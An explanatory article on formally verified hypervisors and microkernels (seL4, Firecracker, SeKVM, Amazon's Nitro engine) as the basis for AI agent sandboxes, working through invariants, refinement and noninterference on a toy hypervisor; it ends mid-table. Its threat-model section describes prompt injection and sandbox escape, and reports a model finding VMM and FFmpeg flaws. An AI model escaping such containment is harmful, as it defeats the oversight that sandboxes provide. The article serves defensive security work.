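# Formal verification of hypervisors and microkernels as a basis for secure AI sandboxes

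## What an AI sandbox depends on

An AI sandbox is a computing environment that limits what the program inside it can read, change and reach. Developers use sandboxes to contain AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other services. On most machines, an operating-system kernel or a hypervisor enforces these limits, and a flaw in that software can defeat them. Formal verification addresses such flaws with a machine-checkable mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property in every case. seL4 was the first operating-system kernel with such a proof for its implementation (Heiser, *seL4*, 2026). In 2026 Amazon added a verified hypervisor component to its commercial cloud. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, by the Amazon engineer Saidi, calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor.

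*SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, sorts sandboxes by where their boundary lies. Some, such as Linux containers, share the host's kernel, which keeps them apart. Language runtimes such as the Java Virtual Machine confine the programs they execute. Virtual machines give each workload its own kernel, with a hypervisor underneath. The paper also reports, partly on anecdotal grounds, that most people who use coding agents run them without a sandbox.

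### One command inside a virtual machine

Docker sells a sandbox that runs each coding agent in its own microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, according to its *Isolation layers*. Suppose an agent there tries to install a software library whose name the language model made up, and an attacker who guessed that name has already published malware under it (*SideKernel* lists this among the known risks of coding agents). The malware then runs with whatever rights the agent had.

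Several layers separate that code from the host, the physical computer underneath. Products differ in the details, so one well-documented design serves as the example here. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the software Amazon uses to isolate customers' code in its Lambda service.

The malware starts as an ordinary process. Processes run in an unprivileged mode, while the kernel is the part of the operating system that runs with full hardware privilege. To do anything beyond computing on its own memory, such as opening a file or sending a packet, a process has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. Inside a virtual machine, the guest kernel handles these requests ("guest" refers to the operating system and programs in a virtual machine). It also applies file permissions and keeps processes out of each other's memory. Firecracker's design treats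 the guest kernel as untrusted, so the outer layers have to contain the malware even after it has taken over the guest kernel completely.

A container lacks this layer, so the malware would make its system calls directly to the host's kernel. Container builders block some of these calls, but programs need many of them. Agache and colleagues cite a count of 224 different system calls for a typical Ubuntu Linux installation, and each blocked call may break some software. A guest kernel can offer the full set without letting the guest do more to the host.

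The hypervisor sits below the guest kernel. It is privileged software that runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. On Arm processors, applications run at privilege level EL0, the guest kernel at EL1 and the hypervisor at EL2, as an article on the chip-design site Design & Reuse explains. The hypervisor can make certain guest operations trap, meaning the processor interrupts the guest and hands control to EL2. It also controls memory, and most of the isolation depends on that control.

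Intel's *Agilex™ 7 Hard Processor System Technical Reference Manual*, which covers a chip with Arm cores, describes address translation in two stages. The guest kernel's page tables turn the virtual address that a program uses into an intermediate address, which the guest treats as physical memory. A second set of tables then turns the intermediate address into a real one. This is stage-2 translation, and the hypervisor owns its tables. If s₁ stands for the guest's tables and s₂ for the hypervisor's, a program that uses virtual address v reaches physical address

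s₂(s₁(v)).

Malware that controls the guest kernel can rewrite s₁, but every address it reaches still lies in the range of s₂. The processor refuses any access for which s₂ has no entry. Two guests that are not meant to share memory are therefore separate in memory if the ranges of their stage-2 tables have no page in common and neither range includes the hypervisor's own memory, which holds the tables. Devices such as network cards can write to memory without going through the processor's page tables, so hardware called an IOMMU must limit which memory each device can access.

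The processor does the lookups, but software has to fill in the tables and sometimes makes mistakes. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (July 2026) reported a flaw in how KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, handles guest memory on x86 processors. The flaw allowed actions inside a guest to corrupt the host's page-table data. Hosts were at risk if they let untrusted guests run their own virtual machines. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported that the flaw was 16 years old and had no known attacks in the wild, though a public demonstration existed.

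A guest needs devices as well as memory. To send data out, the guest kernel places a request in memory and writes to a register of a network card that exists only in software. The processor suspends the guest, and KVM passes the event to the virtual machine monitor (VMM), the program that emulates devices and handles events for the virtual machine. Firecracker is a VMM that runs as a separate process for each virtual machine. That process reads the request and has the host's kernel send the data.

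Every byte of that request comes from the guest, which makes the VMM an obvious target. Firecracker's developers kept it small for this reason. It emulates network and disk devices, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller, while QEMU, an older and more general VMM, emulates more than 40 devices. It also gives the guest raw disk blocks instead of access to the host's file system, because file systems are large and complicated code. VMMs still have flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic language model found one in a production VMM written in a language designed to prevent memory errors. The flaw could let a malicious guest write out of bounds in the host process's memory. The model did not turn it into a working attack.

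An attacker who breaks out of a Firecracker virtual machine into its virtual machine monitor (VMM) process is still inside a second sandbox. A wrapper called the jailer restricts that process to an almost empty file system and 24 system calls, with limits on their arguments. The only layer beyond this sandbox is the host's Linux kernel.

### How much code has to be right

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a security claim is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold. In the Firecracker design, the TCB for the claim "this guest cannot read the host's files" includes the processor, KVM and the host's Linux kernel, but not the guest kernel.

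A June 2026 version of the Linux kernel has about 43.2 million lines in all files, about 32.4 million of them program code, according to several counting tools the blogger sk ran for *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*. Drivers account for most of the growth, and the drivers for AMD graphics chips alone come to about 6.35 million lines. Any one computer loads a small part of this code, so the total overstates what a given host exposes. The exposed part is still large, since KVM alone had about 120,000 lines in 2020, by the count of Agache and colleagues.

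A microkernel is a kernel limited to a few basic mechanisms, with drivers, file systems and networking moved into ordinary processes. seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines. Heiser, who works on seL4, applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines to mainstream systems and estimates that they contain thousands of faults. Taken literally, the rule gives 32,000 to 97,000 bugs for 32.4 million lines. For a kernel of seL4's size it gives 10 to 36, which is far fewer but still enough for an attacker who needs only one. Heiser makes the same point by noting that the commercial microkernels QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx have all had critical vulnerabilities.

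The stronger argument for a small kernel is that people can formally verify it. Heiser estimates that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as large takes about a hundred times the work. This makes it impractical to prove Linux correct by hand.

Hypervisors can shrink in the same way. Amazon's engineers trace their design to the separation kernel, a term John Rushby coined in 1981 for a minimal component that partitions a system into isolated compartments. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that such a kernel enforces the partition and leaves all decisions about allocating resources to other software. A microkernel can also serve as the hypervisor. On seL4, each virtual machine has its own VMM, which runs as an unprivileged process.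 A guest that breaks into its VMM gains only what that process can reach, so Heiser excludes the VMM from the TCB for isolation between virtual machines. Firecracker's jailer also confines the VMM, but it relies on Linux to do so.

### Testing and proof

Engineers normally gain confidence in this kind of code through review and testing. One form of testing is fuzzing, which runs a program on millions of randomly generated inputs to find ones that crash it. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but Carlini and colleagues give a good example of one it misses.

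FFmpeg, a widely used video decoding library, keeps a table of which "slice" of a frame each block of the picture belongs to. The table's entries have 16 bits, and the value 65,535 means that the block does not belong to a slice yet. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. Real videos use a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536, so that one slice is numbered 65,535. The decoder then mistakes an empty position for a neighbouring block of that slice and writes outside its memory. The vulnerability dates from 2010. FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in existence, but every fuzzer and human reviewer missed the vulnerability until Anthropic's model found it.

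More testing would help, but it could not cover every possible input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 10²² years.

A proof avoids this problem by reasoning about all the inputs at once. For example, a hypercall, which is a request to a hypervisor as a system call is a request to a kernel, might add a memory page p to a guest's stage-2 tables. The property to prove is that every entry in a guest's tables points to a page belonging to that guest. The proof assumes that this property holds before the call. The code checks who owns p. If the guest doesn't own it, the code returns an error and leaves the tables unchanged. If the guest does own it, the code adds one entry, which points to p. The property still holds after the call in both cases, for any page and any starting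 tables that satisfy it. The same argument must also work for every other hypervisor operation. One operation takes a page back from a guest, and the proof fails there if the code doesn't delete the old entry, which shows the engineer where the bug is.

An attempt to prove that the FFmpeg decoder never writes out of bounds would have failed in a similar way. The proof requires that no slice has the number 65,535, and nothing in the code guaranteed that.

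Two kinds of tool do this work on real systems. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, mechanically checks each step of a proof that a person or a program has written. Heiser describes writing these proofs as labour-intensive and mostly manual. An automatic prover takes code annotated with what each part should do and searches for the proof itself. It usually relies on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. Automatic provers save a lot of labour when they succeed, but they may run out of time on a true statement, which pushes engineers towards designs the prover can handle.

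Neither tool makes testing redundant. Saidi points out that formal verification applies to a model of the system, and Amazon's proofs depend on assumptions such as a correct compiler and correct hardware. Tests run on the actual machine and also cover the parts that nobody has verified yet. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the Amazon proof, describe verification as an extension of review, testing and fuzzing, none of which can show that isolation holds on every execution path.

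### The attacker inside

A threat model states what an attacker can do. A sensible threat model for an AI sandbox assumes that the code inside is hostile, highly capable at finding flaws, and in control of its guest kernel. It also assumes that the code can issue any hypercall in any order and keep attacking for as long as the virtual machine runs.

Code in the sandbox can be hostile even when the language model is not. In the example, the agent made an innocent mistake, and the harm came from malware. An attacker can also cause hostile behavior through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. Cloud providers already plan for customers whose code may be hostile, and in Lambda every component outside a virtual machine treats the code inside as untrusted.

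The assumption about skill is newer. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the FFmpeg and VMM flaws, could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to. This is Anthropic's account of its own model, and more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were unpatched at the time, so outsiders could check little of it. But the published cases are detailed enough to take seriously, and they weaken the old belief that a bug which survived decades of expert attention is probably too hard for anyone to find.

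The best reason to want proofs for an AI sandbox is that a theorem about all inputs holds no matter who chooses them. How well testing protects the sandbox depends on whether the attacker is better at finding flaws than the testers were. A skilled attacker facing a verified hypervisor has to look for flaws in whatever the theorem doesn't cover.

### Three separate questions

"Is this sandbox secure?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

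A sandbox depends partly on whether its isolating code is correct. The malware in the example might send a malformed network request that makes the VMM overwrite its own memory, or find a sequence of hypercalls that leaves a stale entry in the stage-2 tables. Proofs directly address this question for the code they cover.

An AI sandbox also depends on whether the proof's assumptions hold. Without attacking the hypervisor's code, malware might read the same few memory rows so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, an attack called Rowhammer. In that case, Heiser writes of seL4, "all bets are off". Malware might also time its own operations to infer what a neighbouring guest is doing. seL4's proofs don't cover such timing channels because their model of the processor omits timing.

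A sandbox can fail to protect a company because it permits the wrong things. Suppose the agent's working folder contains a password for the company's database, and the virtual machine has ordinary internet access. Malware in the virtual machine can read the password and upload it without escaping, while every layer works as designed. gVisor's *Security Model*, the documentation of a Google sandbox for containers, warns that an attacker need not break out if a vulnerable service is reachable over the network: "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture." *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that sandboxing an agent works only if it mediates all the relevant effects, and asks for a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access, and no credentials without an explicit grant. A proof about the hypervisor would cover one of the five protections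 Docker lists; the others are the network, Docker Engine, workspace and credential proxy.

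## How a proof of isolation is built

Engineers build a proof of isolation in stages. They describe the machine as a set of states with transitions between them and write a specification of what the hypervisor should do. They then prove invariants, which are facts that hold in every state the system can reach, and prove that the code does only what the specification allows. A separate proof shows that the specification isolates the guests from each other, and a final theorem extends that result to the code. A toy hypervisor with two guests and four memory pages is enough to illustrate each stage.

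### States, transitions and a specification

A state records everything the model tracks at one moment. In the toy system the guests are A and B, the pages have the numbers 0 to 3, and a state has three parts:

- own(p) is the owner of page p: A, B or free.
- table(g, x) is the page that guest g reaches at address x through its stage-2 table, or none.
- mem(p) is the content of page p.

At the start, guest A owns page 0, guest B owns page 1, and each has its page at address 0. Pages 2 and 3 are free.

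*Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, models a kernel as a system that moves from one state to the next by transitions, with transitions for system calls, interrupts, exceptions and the ordinary reads and writes of user programs. A hostile guest can do nothing except trigger these transitions in some order, and the theorem covers every order.

A proof of isolation covers only what its model includes. *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013) gives an example. Suppose someone moves the kernel to a processor with extra registers and forgets to add code that clears them when the kernel switches between partitions, the isolated compartments of the system. If the model omits these registers, the proof may still go through even though one partition can read what another left in them.

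The toy's memory allocation follows SeKVM, a verified version of Linux's KVM. Li, Li and colleagues, in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, split KVM into a small verified core and a large untrusted part that includes the host's Linux kernel. The untrusted part proposes which page a guest should get, and the core checks the proposal before it changes the guest's table. In the toy, an untrusted program called the manager makes these proposals with a "map page" hypercall:

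```
map(g, x, p):
    if p > 3 or own(p) ≠ free or table(g, x) ≠ none:
        return error
    own(p) := g
    table(g, x) := p
    return success
```

A second hypercall, unmap(g, x), clears an entry and marks its page as free.

The standard way to state what such an operation does is a Hoare triple, {P} f {Q}. P is a condition on the state before f runs (the precondition) and Q is a condition on the state afterwards (the postcondition). The triple holds if, from every state that satisfies P, every state in which f can finish satisfies Q. For example:

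{own(2) = free and table(A, 1) = none} map(A, 1, 2) {own(2) = A and table(A, 1) = 2}

Under this definition, known as partial correctness, a program that never finishes satisfies every triple. Total correctness also requires that f always finishes without a runtime error. Amazon's engineers proved total correctness for the Nitro Isolation Engine. Mulligan (2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*) lists memory safety and termination as corollaries.

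To prove a triple, a tool can work backwards from Q. The weakest precondition wp(f, Q) is the condition that holds in exactly those states from which f is certain to finish with Q true. The total-correctness triple {P} f {Q} therefore means the same as

P ⇒ wp(f, Q).

In an example from Amazon Science, the weakest precondition of the expression x + y is that the sum does not overflow. For an assignment v := e, the tool replaces v with e throughout the postcondition Q. For two commands in a row, it computes the precondition of the second and uses that as the postcondition of the first. For an if-statement, it computes a precondition for each branch. A loop has no fixed number of steps, so someone usually has to supply a condition that holds on every pass.

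### An invariant for the page tables

The toy's designer wants no private page to appear in both guests' tables:

if table(A, x) = p, then table(B, y) ≠ p, for all x, y and p.

(A real hypervisor would also have pages that guests share on purpose. It can mark them in the ownership table and restrict the condition to the rest.)

This goal is right, but the induction doesn't go through with it alone. Consider a state in which own(2) = free although B's table has an entry for page 2. The goal holds there, since A has no entry for page 2. But if the manager now calls map(A, 1, 2), the hypercall finds the page marked as free and gives it to A as well. The real system never gets into such a state, and the proof has to establish that. The remedy is a stronger invariant, the ownership property from the earlier hypercall example:

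Inv: if table(g, x) = p, then own(p) = g.

Inv implies the goal because a page has only one owner, and Inv holds at the start. The remaining step is to prove {Inv} map(g, x, p) {Inv} for every g, x and p, which means that if Inv holds before the call, it still holds when the call returns.

As in that example, a failed check changes nothing. Here, a successful call also changes the page's owner, which could break Inv for an older entry. But no table had an entry for p before the call, because own(p) was free and Inv requires a guest to own any page that has an entry. The only entry for p is now the new one in g's table, and g owns the page.

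The proof for unmap needs another invariant, that no table lists a page twice. If page 1 appeared twice in B's table, unmap would clear one entry and mark the page as free while the other entry still pointed to it. The invariant holds because map only adds free pages, and free pages have no entries. Proofs about real kernels accumulate invariants in the same way. The 2013 seL4 paper puts the functional correctness proof at around 25 person-years and attributes much of that effort to invariants.

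In the toy example, a write to A's table obviously leaves B's table alone. In real code, both tables are words in memory that the program reaches through pointers, and two pointers may lead to the same word. Separation logic handles this by writing P ∗ Q for "memory splits into two parts that don't overlap, one satisfying P and the other Q", and ℓ ↦ v for "the location ℓ holds v". Its frame rule extends a proof about a small part of memory to a larger one. If {P} f {Q} holds, then so does {P ∗ R} f {Q ∗ R}, for any R about memory that f doesn't need. An engineer can therefore verify map against only the two words it changes, and the rule guarantees that B's table, described by R, stays the same. Without the rule, every specification would need a long list of things that don't change. According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, Amazon's team built a separation logic on top of the proof assistant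 Isabelle/HOL and applied it to code in μRust, a restricted form of the language Rust.

### From the specification to the code

So far the argument has treated own and table as mathematical functions. The actual code might store owners in an array of bytes, with 0 for free, 1 for A and 2 for B, and pack each table entry into a 64-bit word with a page address and some permission bits. Refinement connects the two levels. Murray and colleagues define it as inclusion of behaviours. If runs(M, s, e) is the set of states that machine M can reach from s through the sequence of events e, the code refines the specification when

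runs(code, s, e) ⊆ runs(specification, s, e), for every s and e.

Nobody can list all the runs, so the usual proof is a forward simulation. The engineer defines a relation R that pairs each specification state a with the code states c that represent it. In the toy, R requires that byte p of the array encode own(p) and that the words of each stage-2 table encode table(g, x). The proof then shows that the starting states match and that R survives every step:

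if R(a, c) holds and the code can step from c to c′, then the specification can go from a to some a′, in zero or more steps, such that R(a′, c′) holds.

R must also ensure that matching states look the same from outside. By induction, every run of the code then has a matching run of the specification.

Suppose the programmer forgets the test p > 3 and the manager asks for page 9. The specification returns an error and changes nothing. The code reads past the end of the owner array and, if it finds a 0 there, maps the page. No specification step matches this one, so the simulation proof fails at the faulty line.

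Once the refinement proof is complete, anything true of all runs of the specification, including Inv, is also true of the code. Murray and colleagues estimate that reasoning about seL4's specification takes about a tenth of the effort of reasoning directly about its C code.

But a faithful implementation of an insecure specification is insecure. Murray and Sewell write in *Above and beyond* that a cynic would say functional correctness shows only that seL4 has no bugs beyond those in its specification or the C compiler. Experience with SeKVM supports this view. Li and colleagues found various bugs while verifying its core, most of them through the security proofs after checking the code against its specification had not exposed them.

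### Integrity

A security proof starts from a policy that states who may send information to whom. In the toy, the manager may send information to both guests, since it decides which pages they get. The guests may not send information to each other or to the manager. Each party also needs a definition of what it can observe:

- view(A, s) is A's table in state s and the contents of the pages in it. B's view has the same form.
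- view(manager, s) is the ownership record and both tables, without the contents of any page.

Integrity means that nobody can change what they have no right to change. Murray and colleagues state it for a single step. If the party causing an event may not send information to party d, and the event takes the system from s to s′, then

view(d, s′) = view(d, s).

For guests that write to memory, this follows from Inv. B can write only to pages in its own table. Under Inv, B owns those pages, so none of them is in A's table, and A's view stays the same. The condition concerns one run at a time, so ordinary Hoare triples can express it.

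seL4 needs more than this because programs there can pass access rights to each other. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, describe the policy as a graph whose nodes are groups of programs and objects and whose edges are rights such as read, write and send. They prove that every change to the system stays within the rights of the program that is running. They also prove authority confinement, which means that no sequence of operations gives a program more rights than the graph allows, provided the graph meets certain conditions. Together these results put a limit on what a component can alter without anyone reading its code. Sewell and colleagues had a Linux guest with millions of lines in mind, and the same reasoning applies to a virtual machine that runs whatever an AI agent writes.

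### Confidentiality and the page nobody erased

Suppose B stores an encryption key in page 1. The manager calls unmap(B, 0), which frees page 1, and then map(A, 1, 1), which gives the page to A. When A reads the page, it gets B's key, even though Inv held throughout and page 1 was never in two tables at once.

The specification didn't require erasing pages, so code that doesn't erase them still refines it. Integrity also holds, because A's view changed only through the manager, which is allowed to influence A. Detecting this leak requires a property that compares two runs.

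That property is noninterference: one party's secrets make no difference to what another party can observe. Two states s and t are indistinguishable to party d if view(d, s) = view(d, t). The proof has to show that steps preserve this. In slightly simplified form, the condition of Murray and colleagues reads as follows. Take any reachable states s and t that are indistinguishable to d, and any event e. If the party causing e may send information to d, assume that s and t are indistinguishable to that party too. Then, if e takes s to s′ and t to t′,

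view(d, s′) = view(d, t′).

What d observes after a step can depend only on what d observed before it and, if the acting party is allowed to inform d, on what that party observed. A program can break this condition without copying any data. Amazon Science describes a machine with a private and a public register, where a program tests the private register and, depending on the result, sets the public one to 1. Anyone who reads the public register then learns something about the private one.

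For the unerased page, the proof has to cover two states, s and t, just after the unmap call that are identical except that page 1 contains the key K in s and a different key K′ in t. The page is in nobody's table and the manager can't see contents, so the states look the same to A and to the manager. After map(A, 1, 1) runs in both, A's view includes K in one result and K′ in the other. The proof would need K = K′, which is false in general, so the engineer is left with an open goal in the proof assistant about the content of page 1.

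Adding the line mem(p) := zeros to map, before the page enters the table, fixes the proof for observer A. The two states are indistinguishable to the manager, which can see the ownership record and the tables, so these are the same in both states and the check succeeds in both or fails in both. If it fails, neither state changes. If it succeeds and the page goes to A, the page contains zeros in both resulting states. If the page goes to B, it was free beforehand, so by Inv it was not in A's table, and erasing it does not change A's view. Erasing the page in unmap would also work, but the proof would then need an invariant that free pages contain only zeros.

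Real hypervisors follow the same rule. SeKVM's core clears a freed page before the untrusted part can reallocate it, and Amazon's engine scrubs guest memory before reuse. The seL4 team found a less obvious case on Arm processors, where all threads shared one page of memory holding data about the running thread. The team had to prove that a switch between partitions left nothing from the old partition in that page.

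The condition covers single steps, but an attacker may take millions. Induction extends it to whole runs, because views that start equal and stay equal at every step are equal at the end. John Rushby developed such step-by-step conditions, known as unwinding conditions, and checked the underlying lemmas by machine. Von Oheimb later formalised a variant in Isabelle/HOL and used it on an Infineon chip, according to *Formalization of security* (2026). Murray and colleagues proved that their version is equivalent to the property for whole runs, so any system that has the property also meets the step-by-step conditions.

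The full condition also covers the scheduler, which chooses the partition that runs next. If a kernel ran partition A only while partition B was idle, A could learn about B's activity without accessing B's memory. To rule this out, the proof must show that the scheduler's choice never depends on the partitions' own data.

### Information that is supposed to get out

Strict noninterference forbids too much, because a virtual machine that isn't allowed to send anything out can't use a network. Suppose the manager in the toy system shares a page with A and sends the packets A writes there. The manager's view then depends on what A writes, so the proof fails even though the system is doing what its owner wants. This kind of deliberate release of information is called declassification.

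One solution is a policy that allows information to flow only through a particular intermediary. For example, A may send to an encryption component, which may send to the network, but A may not send to the network directly. This is called intransitive noninterference, because A doesn't gain permission to send to the network from being allowed to send to a component that can.

SeKVM uses a different method, which Li and colleagues call a data oracle. When the manager reads data that a guest has released on purpose, the model replaces the real value with the next number from a made-up sequence that depends only on the reader's state. Encrypted packets therefore look the same in both runs, whatever the guest encrypted, and any remaining difference must come from an unintended leak. The proof covers every possible sequence of numbers. Amazon's theorem has a similar exception. Becker, Chong and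 colleagues describe the theorem as preserving indistinguishability "up to permitted declassification flows".

These exceptions determine how much the theorem guarantees. A long enough list of permitted flows would make it true of almost any hypervisor, so anyone relying on a confidentiality result should read that list first.

### Why refinement can lose a secret

The security proof is about the specification, and refinement should extend the result to the code. This works for the invariant Inv, but it can fail for confidentiality.

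In a variant of the toy, the manager asks for "any free page" instead of naming one, and the specification leaves the choice open. If pages 2 and 3 are free, the result may be either one. A correct refinement of this specification can leak B's data, even though the specification could reasonably be called secure because the set of possible outcomes doesn't depend on that data. For example, the code could look at the first bit of B's memory and pick page 2 if it is 0 and page 3 if it is 1. The specification allows both choices, so the code is a correct refinement. But the manager can see which page it got, so it learns one bit of B's memory. It could read the rest by repeating this with other bits.

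Murray and colleagues avoid the problem with a stricter security condition. If a step from one state can end in two different ways, the two results must look the same to every party. A specification that leaves a visible choice open fails the security proof until its author settles that choice, for example by always taking the free page with the lowest number. Refinement then preserves confidentiality, because the condition applies to every pair of steps the specification can take, and the code's steps are a subset of those.

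The 2013 seL4 paper attributes about 23 of the roughly 51 person-months spent on seL4's information-flow proof to making the specification more deterministic. This work also exposed several places where the C code made choices, visible to user programs, that depended on data the specification didn't mention. Each showed up as a nondeterministic choice, which the proof did not allow. *Granite* (2026) applies a similar idea to processor designs, using deterministic specifications that describe behaviour cycle by cycle.

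The choice of the relation R can also conceal leaks. In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a message queue that only the receiver should be able to inspect. In the specification, a message sent to a full queue is dropped without notice. In the code, the sender gets an error. If R compares only the messages in the queue, the code counts as a refinement, although the receiver can now signal to the sender by letting the queue fill up or emptying it. They prevent this by adding conditions to the simulation. Whenever a step of the code makes a difference that some party could observe, the matching step of the specification must make one too, and the policy must treat both steps alike. In two case studies, this added little to the work of an ordinary refinement proof. In one of them, on a standard for partitioned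 operating systems, they found that two covert channels known from the single-core version were also present in the multicore version.

Multiple processors make the proof even harder, because one can read a table while another is halfway through changing it. The "security-preserving layers" developed for SeKVM keep these intermediate states visible in the proof.

With these precautions, the specification satisfies noninterference, the code refines the specification, and refinement preserves noninterference, so the code satisfies it too. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a proof that extends this chain for seL4 by showing that the binary matches the C code.

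### Trusting the proof checker

A proof assistant is a large program, and it has bugs like any other. Isabelle limits the damage by letting only a small part of its code, called the kernel, create theorems. Every proof step has to pass through the kernel, which rejects wrong steps, so the search tools and proof scripts around it don't need to be reliable. A bug in the kernel itself could still let a false theorem through. The 2013 seL4 paper notes that people can export the finished proof and run it through several small, independently written checkers, and it calls errors in the proof "a non-issue in practice". That seems fair for anyone who runs those checkers, because all of them would have to accept the same false step. Amazon Science reports that Isabelle could check the quarter-million lines for the Nitro Isolation Engine in half an hour on an ordinary laptop.

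Errors are more likely in what people give the checker. The proof is about a mathematical copy of the program. For SeKVM, a tool translated the C code into the proof assistant Rocq, but Li and colleagues translated the assembly code by hand. A mistake in the hand translation would produce a valid proof about a slightly different program. Assumptions need care too, because contradictory ones can be used to prove anything. Most proof assistants also let users mark a step as "to be proved later", so a reviewer has to confirm that no such marks remain.

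The checker also can't verify that a definition means what its author intended. Suppose the toy's designer had defined view(A, s) as A's table alone and forgotten to include the contents of the pages. Isabelle would then accept a proof of noninterference for the original hypercall, which leaks B's key to A.

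## The seL4 microkernel: its proofs and their limits

seL4 was the first kernel with a verified implementation, so it has the longest record of use after verification. The Trustworthy Systems group, now part of UNSW Sydney, created it. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the group finished the first proof on 29 July 2009, when it removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's placeholder for an unproved step. The Foundation maintains the kernel and publishes its proofs, release notes and defects, so readers can compare what was proved with what later went wrong.

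### A design that keeps the proof small

According to Heiser, seL4 provides only threads, address spaces, calls to services in other processes, a simple synchronisation signal, bounded processor time, and the handling of interrupts and exceptions. The kernel includes a function only if it can't work in user mode. The kernel's parts depend on each other so heavily that engineers can't verify them as separate modules, which makes small size even more important.

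The developers still simplify the kernel to make the proofs easier. On 64-bit Arm, the kernel used to have separate kinds of object for different levels of the page tables. Version 13 replaced them with one kind, partly because the smaller implementation would be easier to verify, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024).

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a reference to one kernel object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, combined with rights to use it. Programs can't forge capabilities, and a process can act on an object only through a capability it holds. This prevents a problem known as the confused deputy. Suppose a service may write to many pages, and a program asks it to store a result in a page that the program itself may not touch. If the kernel checks only the service's rights, the write succeeds. On seL4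 the program can identify the target by passing a capability for it, and it has none for that page. Heiser claims that every other verified kernel uses access-control lists instead and is open to this attack.

seL4 manages memory in an unusual way. At startup it keeps enough for its fixed data and a bounded stack, and gives capabilities for the rest to the first user process, which acts as the system's resource manager. This memory is "untyped", and a process has to convert it into a specific kind of object before using it. These objects include pages for user data, page tables and the records that describe threads.

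For example, the manager on a machine with 64 GB of memory might give 8 GB each to the virtual machine monitors (VMMs) that run guests A and B. If malware takes over A's VMM and creates threads endlessly, each new thread record uses part of A's 8 GB. Eventually A's requests fail, but B and the kernel lose no memory. The kernel can't run out of memory because it has no heap, the general pool from which a program allocates memory as it runs.

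This also simplifies the proof, which doesn't need to cover an allocation policy because the kernel doesn't decide who gets memory. The proof must still show that two objects never overlap. The manager can revoke a capability, which cancels every copy derived from it and lets the memory become untyped again. The toy hypervisor's unmap call did something similar for a single table entry.

Each guest has its own VMM to emulate devices, so the kernel does little for virtual machines. It manages the stage-2 tables and an object called a VCPU, which stores a virtual processor's registers while the guest isn't running.

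### From the specification to the binary

The functional-correctness proof connects an abstract specification to a more detailed design, and the design to the C code. *Which code is verified?* explains that every function in the C file used for the proof is verified, covered by an explicit assumption, or never called. The proof fails if a function fits none of these cases, so nobody can leave one out by accident.

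The security proofs build on this result. Besides integrity and confidentiality, they cover availability: one application can't interfere with another's access to resources. These guarantees depend on the system's configuration, as the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains. Integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between "domains", groups of threads that the scheduler runs in separate time slots. If an operator puts two guests in the same domain, the theorem doesn't rule out leaks between them.

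A language called capDL lets developers specify which capabilities each component gets. A verified program then sets up the system to match. This reduces the chance of a configuration mistake, although developers still have to write the specification correctly.

The last step deals with the compiler. The developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably has bugs. GCC might also interpret code differently from the proof because the C standard is ambiguous. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) includes a fix for an error that GCC 14.2 made when compiling a seL4 call on RISC-V.

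Verifying GCC would be an enormous project, so the team checks the compiler's output instead. A separate set of tools proves that the finished binary behaves as the functional-correctness proof assumes the C code behaves. This technique, called translation validation, applies to one binary at a time, so developers have to repeat it after each change, but it works regardless of bugs elsewhere in GCC. The tools include the SMT solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* rates as less trustworthy than the proof assistants used alongside them.

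seL4 also has an analysis of its worst-case execution time, which gives an upper limit on how long kernel operations take. The original analysis became outdated because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. Heiser's group has since redone it for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

By Heiser's figures, the first functional-correctness proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The 11 person-years exclude the reusable frameworks the team had to build, which probably explains much of the difference from the 25 person-years in the 2013 seL4 paper. A team planning a similar kernel with the existing tools can use the lower figure as a guide, while a team that needs new tools should expect an effort closer to the higher one.

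The seL4 proofs now have well over a million lines, and developers have to update them when verified code changes. In version 16, they left an inconsistent constant in place because correcting it would have broken existing programs and required changes to the proofs.

### Which versions have which proofs

Only some versions of seL4 are verified. The kernel runs on several processor architectures, each with optional features, and each combination needs its own proof. The table below combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with results announced up to early October 2026. A dash means the Foundation lists no completed proof.

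| Version | Hypervisor mode | Code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm as hypervisor | yes | yes | – | – | – |
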